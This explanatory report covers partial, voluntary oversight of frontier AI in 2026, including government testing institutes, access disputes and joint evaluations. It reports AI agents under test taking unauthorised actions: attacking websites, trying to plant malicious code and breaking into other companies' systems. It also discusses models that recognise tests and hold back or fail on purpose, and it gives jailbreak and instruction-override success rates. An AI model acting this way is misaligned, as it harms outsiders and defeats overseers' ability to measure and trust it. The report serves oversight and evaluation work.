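# Partial oversight of frontier AI before a comprehensive international agreement

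## What partial oversight is, and why it came first

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Developers, the companies that train these models, are mostly in the United States and China. Oversight means that people outside a developer find out what its models can do, check how the developer handles them, and can act on what they learn.

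As of December 2026, no binding international agreement covers every country able to host frontier AI development. Oversight has instead grown out of partial arrangements, each covering only some countries, developers or risks. Examples include a government institute that tests models from willing companies, a law on safety audits in a single US state, and a contract that lets outside evaluators work inside one company.

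In some partial arrangements, a defined group of parties accepts inspection while everyone outside the group remains free of it. "Enclave" is a useful description of such an arrangement, but it is not an established term in law or AI governance research. A developer that admits outside inspectors while its competitors refuse them forms an enclave of one. A hotline on which two governments warn each other of accidents is also partial, but it is not an enclave because neither government inspects the other.

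### What overseers do

The work divides into six functions: getting access to models, testing them, setting standards, receiving incident reports, verifying promises, and stopping a training run or a release.

Oversight begins with access. The most limited form is what any customer has, the ability to type a request and read the answer. Deeper access includes a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves), its training records, and the staff who know its faults. Governments have little power to demand any of this. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson (2026) describes regulators that cannot compel full disclosure of training data, model designs or safety test results, and so depend on voluntary access agreements or what developers choose to report.

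Evaluators then give the model tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. This is called pre-deployment testing when it happens before the model reaches customers. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026) describes one such exercise from July 2026, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave a cybersecurity challenge to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people online, and one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale.

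Standards define what counts as a competent test and what result is good enough, but they do not enforce themselves. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that a standard can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but governments still have to decide who must comply, who inspects, and what the penalty for failure is.

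Incident reports let a developer warn others about a failure they may also face. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, when neither an operator nor an attacker directed it. No common international record of such failures exists, as Eurasia Review notes, so a company may not learn of a fault that evaluators in another country found in the same model it runs.

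Verification means checking that a party does what it has promised, without taking its word for it. This differs from testing, which measures a model rather than a party's conduct. For example, if a developer promises to keep a model switched off until it has repaired a fault, a verifier needs a way to confirm that the model is not running.

The power to stop a training run or a release is the bluntest of the six, and governments have already used something close to it. In June 2026 a US government directive required the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update reports that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction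 and how anyone could review it. A stop order is hard to justify or contest when nobody outside the company and the government has tested the model. The year's best-known incidents all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, so a power to stop only releases would have come too late to prevent them.

Different bodies can perform the six functions. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new international bodies into seven models by purpose, including scientific consensus-building, coordination of regulation, enforcement of restrictions, and emergency response. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a similar distinction in September 2026, citing the International Telecommunication Union as an example for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for verification. A government or a company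 can therefore take up one function before the others are in place.

### Why no comprehensive agreement exists

The first obstacle to a comprehensive agreement is rivalry between the United States and China. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses, so Chatham House argues that it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. A government that believes it is ahead also has little reason to accept limits that would bind both sides equally. After meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

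China's public position is more supportive of international rules. Its ambassador told the UN Security Council that same month that states should form a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". But according to the Chatham House paper, China cannot accept provisions that give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes.

Meanwhile, the United States and China are each gathering partners. Twenty-nine countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China, according to Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposed closed, exclusive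 groupings in the field, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The US government has also stated its opposition to global oversight as a matter of principle. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, in the words that Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council a day later that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He urged other governments to legislate for their own people, as Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) records. ("Superintelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

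The administration objects to an international body with authority over American companies, but not to every form of cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the administration saw potential benefits in working with partners on some issues, and Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes continuing talks with allies about responses to certain national security threats. The administration has also agreed with China to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.

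Verification would be difficult even between governments that wanted a treaty. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht lists what enforceable rules would require of the two leading powers. Outsiders would need access to closely guarded weights and training processes, or at least to confidential institutions that carry out the checks. Governments would have to accept oversight of where advanced chips go, including smuggled ones. Developers would wait longer before each release and might have to reveal a model's size or how much computation went into it, both of which a rival would like to know. Leicht grants that researchers have made verification more technically feasible, but they have not made it trustworthy to governments that suspect each other of spying. Earlier agreements on civil technology mostly avoided sharing security secrets. Leicht thinks an AI agreement could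 not avoid this, which makes it more like a disarmament agreement.

Researchers who study the design of such agreements are unsure as well. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that it was too soon to tell whether a system based on verification would be more feasible than one that stops the technology from spreading or one that gives an international body a monopoly. Rivals can reach some understandings without verification, as Trump and Xi did in November 2026 when they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

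Partial arrangements came first because they avoid these obstacles. A state can pass a law without asking its rivals, a developer can give an evaluator access by contract, and allied governments can compare testing methods without showing their companies' model weights to an adversary. However, the developers and states with the most to hide can stay outside these arrangements.

### Stalled or revived

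Leicht gives two reasons, beyond the attitudes of two governments, for believing that international AI governance has stalled. First, he argues that states disagree about how much AI matters, and so about what they would give up for an agreement. His evidence is the response to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. India and the European Union had good reason to bargain hard over their treatment but, in his reading, barely tried. Second, he argues that treaties move too slowly. Negotiations take years, governments change their minds about AI in the meantime, and each change reopens the bargain. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as technical market regulation and almost failed once AI became a matter for heads of government.

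Chatham House also points to a mismatch between public and industry resources. The EU allocated €1 billion to enforcing and implementing its AI Act, while an industry estimate put the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion. The paper warns that UN bodies work by consensus, which tends to weaken an agreement to what the least willing member will accept. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and treats incompatible national rules as a lasting condition, although it is more about the use of AI in businesses and public services than the control of frontier models.

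The opposing argument starts from the incidents of 2026, above all the one in July in which AI agents under evaluation at the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, examined the breach. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across national boundaries. On this argument, no state can protect itself by regulating its own companies if AI agents from another state can reach its networks.

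Diplomatic activity rose quickly after that. Twenty-two leaders called for mandatory testing and for states to explore an international institution, and Balakrishnan proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiating such a convention. The Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

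These two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Leicht argued that agreement would come after a shock and cover a narrow problem. He thinks the most useful precedent may be the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won the support of China, Russia and the United States, although it did not last. Wilkinson also expects a crisis to make agreement possible, and recommends that governments prepare treaty texts and modular agreements beforehand. On this view, the events of 2026 are a first test of the theory, and so far they have produced narrow measures. In November the US Treasury Secretary spoke of working out with China how the two governments could warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems, though VOA reported that the emergency mechanism under discussion was not yet operational.

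The United States, whose position would count most, shows little sign of moving toward a general agreement. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Kratsios telling the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He said much the same a year later, two days after the UN panel released its findings. An incident without deaths or lasting damage may be too small to change a government's calculation. The talks and some limited cooperation can fairly be called "revived", but a comprehensive agreement can't yet.

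### Which functions need other countries

International cooperation takes time and resources, so it makes sense to ask where it is worthwhile. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examines nine policy areas concerning data, computing power and models, using four factors that give states a reason to act together: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability.

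Cross-border externalities are effects that fall on people outside the state where a developer works. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on a government health statistics portal. A later review found no sensitive personal data was involved, but Australia had no authority over the evaluation the agent came from. This factor matters a great deal for incident reports, because the country that suffers a failure may be the last to learn its cause.

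Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Arbitrage matters most for binding requirements and for the power to stop a training run, because a developer that faces a strict rule in one country may train its next model in another.

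Capacity is uneven because few governments have the staff and computing power to examine a frontier model. This makes testing the obvious function to share, because one well-equipped institute could supply results to many countries that could not produce their own. Interoperability means that one country's tests, standards and reports are usable in another. Without it, a developer repeats the same work for each regulator, and the regulators cannot compare their findings.

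Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international action in several areas, including the oversight of compute providers, the companies that supply computing power to developers. Their factors measure what states would gain by acting together, not whether they will. Stopping a dangerous training run scores high on cross-border effects and on arbitrage, but it is also the function a leading power is least likely to hand over. Shared testing methods and incident reports offer a large gain with a smaller loss of control, so cooperation is more likely to begin there.

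### Six questions for every arrangement

Arrangements as different as a treaty network and a company's contract with an evaluator are hard to compare by their stated aims, but we can compare them by asking six questions about their design.

1. Whom does the arrangement cover? The number of members can mislead. The 22 leaders who called for controls in September 2026 did not include those of the United States or China, where most frontier developers are.
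2. What can the overseers see? An evaluator with a customer's view of a model may miss a fault that the training records would reveal.
3. What can they require? Some overseers can only give advice. Others can demand a repair, or forbid a release until the developer has made one.
4. Who pays and appoints them? A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can also replace an inconvenient one.
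5. What do they publish? Outsiders need enough detail to judge the work, but a full account of a security flaw may help an attacker. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose proposal Biometric Update summarises, would have evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest and keep findings confidential where they could assist an attack.
6. How can others join? An arrangement may admit new members on published terms, by invitation or not at all. It may also gain reach without new members, if other governments agree to accept its test results as their own.

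## The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier AI, but neither can force a developer to hand over a model. Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce.

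Britain is not home to any major AI developer, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. AISI therefore has to ask foreign companies for access to their most valuable unreleased products. CAISI asks companies that its own government can regulate and that have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

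The British government allocated AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. At that rate the allocation would last between three and four years. Because taxpayers fund AISI, a developer cannot dismiss it over an unwelcome finding the way it might dismiss a contractor, but the developer can still decline to provide its next model.

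### Access by agreement

Developers give AISI their models before deployment under voluntary agreements that depend on the companies' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). CAISI works the same way. On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration announced that several leading developers had signed voluntary agreements to give CAISI their frontier models before release, according to the consulting firm EY.

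Testers can get more access to a model than customers do. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that AISI could measure what the models can do without refusals. AISI has also tested successive checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model. These tests provide evidence about behaviour, which testers can collect without seeing a model's weights or training records. That evidence is less useful for explaining why a model behaved as it did.

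Testing can happen before or after release. AISI had access to GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and it tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a month after that model's launch. Developers keep changing their models, so pre-release results can go out of date even when the product's name stays the same.

AISI also tries to defeat the safeguards that customers encounter. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* compared how long AISI's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. They needed minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly 40 times as long. They could still get past some protections in every system they tested.

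AISI publishes results under its own name, in blog posts, technical papers and a regular report on trends. Outsiders can't tell from these which models went untested, because the government does not always say which models AISI has. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke in October 2026 about the latest models under evaluation, he did not name them all.

### One model, from access to publication

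This access let AISI test Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI published its findings the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview continued a steady improvement on these tests, but each one tests a single skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines.

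AISI had built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to measure that. A full attack takes 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. Testers can give partial credit by recording how many steps a model completes with a given amount of computation. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, as the technology news site The Decoder reported in April.

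A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to estimate its success rate precisely. For 6 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

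These networks were also easier targets than many real ones. AISI later described The Last Ones as small and weakly defended, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview could take over every company. But the model had completed both of AISI's simulations, and the testers needed harder ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that AISI was already building tests with active defences.

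### Actions nobody asked for

The Mythos tests measured what a model can do when testers tell it to attack. Another danger is that a model attacks something outside its task. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that this had happened in its own evaluations, during the 122 runs described earlier. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, some of which were attacks on websites.

Because the testers had allowed internet access, a government evaluation caused the kind of incident governments worry about. Private evaluators had similar trouble that summer. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta's Muse model reached the internet and broke into another company, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by the security company Irregular.

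AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release, and it ran its later published tests of that model with the internet off. This protects outsiders, but it also prevents testers from seeing whether a model would stray from its task into other people's systems. To get realistic evidence of how a model behaves, testers have to accept some risk to outsiders or build a convincing imitation of the internet. Even in the closed tests, the models carried out original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

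### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 that made early access to American models more formal. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation.

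Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models qualify. A developer may ask for that decision while it is still developing a model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

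A developer can decline any of these steps. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers two days still complies. The order sets no consequence for a bad result, and one clause rules out reading the framework as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything.

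The framework is also narrower than AISI's work, since it covers only cyber capabilities, while AISI tests chemistry and biology as well. The text does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the institute that houses CAISI is only consulted. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 therefore give it separate access to the models.

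Much of the order is about repairing American computer systems. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies find software flaws and distribute the repairs. Early access to a model lets defenders start this work before attackers get a similar tool. This aim is different from deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and it gives the US government a reason to see a model before anyone else, including an ally.

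### How Britain lost early access and regained it

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. AISI was not among them, though Anthropic had given similar American bodies access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to a House of Commons committee and said that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He also noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

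The wider explanation came later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* explains that the companies had to choose between refusing a long-standing partner and annoying the White House.

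A senior US official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", a remark that Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also quotes. The June executive order has a similar sequence, in which the US government comes first and trusted partners follow, but it presents this as an offer to developers and does not mention blocking a foreign government. British officials, however, told the Financial Times that the Mythos decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

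The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position, and Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI had access to the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the British government had lobbied for the change and that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The US administration had also softened its stance on 9 October, when its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

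About six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement. The block is known to have kept AISI from examining one important model before its launch. It may also have affected the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September, but press accounts leave this unclear. Narayan's announcement did not prove that everything had returned to normal, because the one model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, came from Google, and the September reports had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It had not yet run the same test on other developers' models.

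### Access that others can withdraw

The events of September support the most obvious criticism of voluntary testing, that consent can disappear when it matters most. They also show that the developer's consent is not enough. AISI had good relations with both companies, but a request from their home government still interrupted its work. Narayan did not claim that the new understanding was permanent. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

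AISI's defenders can reply that it quickly regained access and that voluntary cooperation allows deeper testing. De Zoete told Parliament that "trusted relationships" let AISI test a range of models that mark large advances in capability. A company that wants testers to find its model's faults has reason to switch off safeguards for them and explain how the model works, while one acting under legal compulsion may supply only what the law requires.

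A British law would not have solved the September problem by itself. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the White House from asking an American company to refuse testing. The company might then sell its model elsewhere first. The stronger argument for a law is that a company that refused would lose British sales, and its refusal would be public. Some developers now favour mandatory testing themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to be done by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license, though who should do the testing is disputed.

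If American developers denied it access to their models, AISI could still test open-weight models, whose published weights it can download without anyone's permission. It found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. By testing open models, AISI could therefore learn roughly what the American models had been able to do some months before. This would be a poor substitute for access, because AISI's purpose is to warn people before a model is released.

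Prime Minister Andy Burnham has so far relied on persuasion. At the end of November he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also opened AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Other governments can therefore benefit from AISI's work without their own agreements with developers, but like AISI, they depend on American consent.

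### Judging systems that outpace the testers

A test is informative only if the model behaves much as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, or fail on purpose to hide an ability. Either would make the results look more reassuring than they should.

This affects failed attempts much more than successful ones, because a model can hide an ability but cannot fake a completed attack on a network that the testers control. Mythos Preview showed that it had the ability when it finished all 32 steps, whatever it had worked out about its situation. A model that fails may have lacked the right instructions or held back. AISI therefore says that its December results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling".

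Conduct is harder to judge. The August exercise's figure of 10 runs in 122 may not reflect how models would act elsewhere. It is too low if some models recognised the test and restrained themselves, but could be too high if a model treated an obviously artificial exercise as a game without real victims. More realistic tests would reduce both errors. So would examining how a model was trained, but that requires deeper access than testing its behaviour. The methods are still changing, and in October AISI published technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models (Daws, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, 2026).

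A related difficulty is that the models may be better at the task than the people who set it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded the first time AISI used the test, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete told The Guardian.

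| Model | Completed runs in which it solved Zero Energy | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The figures come from Mathur's account in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also explains an important flaw. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. In effect, they started inside an already breached network. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting point outside the network and one inside. The simulation also had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the models could defeat an alert security team.

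Even so, the testers did not need to match the models' skill to score them, because it is easy to check whether a model has taken over a network, even when nobody foresaw how it would do it. But when a model passes a test every time, the testers can't use that test to measure how much more the model could do, or to tell whether its successor is more dangerous.

Models also improve while testers are building new tests. AISI's trends report of December 2025 found that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, it would grow by about half in the five months that Zero Energy took to build. AISI has since called progress after April 2026 "striking" and sees no evidence of a slowdown. More money and joint tests with other institutes could shorten the work, but new tests will probably keep proving easier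 for the next model than testers had planned.

Other kinds of judgement have no simple check like a captured network. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026), the best-funded government tester in the world, wrote to Burnham about whether people can keep control of more advanced systems. In the letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute warned that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". It added that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, though it remained highly uncertain. A good score on today's tests is some evidence about current models but much weaker evidence about later ones.

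### Whether findings have changed a release

Government testing has probably changed what developers release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, and Narayan has described working directly with developers to find and fix such faults before wide use. These claims come largely from the British government, which has an interest in AISI's success. Still, a developer that learns of a working method for defeating its safeguards has an obvious reason to fix them.

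No finding by AISI or CAISI is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release. The best-known delays of 2026 came from inside the companies. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November and moved the start of its next training run to January. Amodei presented the later training date as a precaution and said that no particular safety or security risk had caused it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A confidential warning from a government tester may have influenced such decisions, but outsiders cannot know, because a developer can act on a warning without mentioning it.

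The findings have had a more visible effect on network defenders. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as obsolete. The British government has also used frontier models in two pilots to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, and officials are trying to repair them faster.

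## The international network of testing institutes

The British and American institutes belong to a network of ten government bodies that test AI or oversee its testing. The other members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network cannot inspect a developer or stop a release. It would help a future treaty mainly by providing a shared way to measure AI models, so that one government could rely on another's test results.

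### From safety to measurement

The members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the network as a forum and sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Members plan to pursue each priority "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the statement does not commit them to sharing anything.

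The United States was the network's first chair, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. At the launch, governments and charitable foundations announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and impersonation. The network itself has no publicly known budget, and its joint work relies on its members' staff.

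After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that Britain took on the new role of Network Coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's founders spoke of reducing harm, but the renamed network concentrates on the science of testing and presents trustworthy tests as a way to encourage people to adopt AI.

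The narrower purpose may have helped keep the United States involved, because comparing test methods gives no international body authority over American companies. The US government still publishes the network's conclusions, for example in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

Those conclusions, published in February 2026, covered eight points of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also listed five questions members had not settled, such as how much evaluators should disclose. The network's latest known meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, when it still had the same ten members and had just completed its first guidance document. The UK AI Security Institute's *International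 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that tests of AI agents would get particular attention next.

### Three teams test one model

Before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in October and November 2024. They chose benchmarks (standard sets of questions) that were probably too easy to separate the best models. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the aim was to learn how to test together.

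One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Even so, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the American score was 96.4%.

The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in the answer length limit and in how the final result was extracted from the text. A model can solve a problem and still get no credit if it reaches the length limit or if the scoring software misses the answer. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the corrections.

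The teams also tested whether the model would invent answers, using SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. They measured this with an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gives).

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Approach to SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
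| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and written reasoning, no examples |

The SQuAD2.0 gap arose because the American team had spent more time refining its instructions, so it measured what the model could do with more help. This was not a mistake the teams could correct, so they reported a range of scores across different approaches. They also discussed registering their methods before a test, which would stop a team from choosing its method after seeing the results.

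The American team ran another test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, though the worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages

Native speakers had a larger part in the next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. The network presented it in Paris in February 2025. The members tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They produced about 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

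*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without identifying which model was which. On average across languages, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% for the other. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the gap could be much larger for particular attacks. In Japan's own test, attempts to make one model ignore its original instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%.

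The AI grader was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Japan's institute considered the grader promising as a screening tool because, in one large set of Japanese answers, it never rejected an answer that people had accepted. For oversight, passing a harmful answer is the more serious error. People judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the grader passed 40 of them. It also passed 19 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers.

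Human graders also disagreed with each other. In one case, the two models were asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, and the answers in English and French were similar. The English grader thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French grader thought it was detailed enough to help. Canada's team found that some copyright questions made no sense under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright there since 2016.

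The human graders could also see the AI grader's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. The reported results came from a single run in each language, and only one person graded the Telugu answers. For later exercises, Vij and colleagues recommended repeated runs, clearer rules for borderline answers, and graders who cannot see earlier verdicts.

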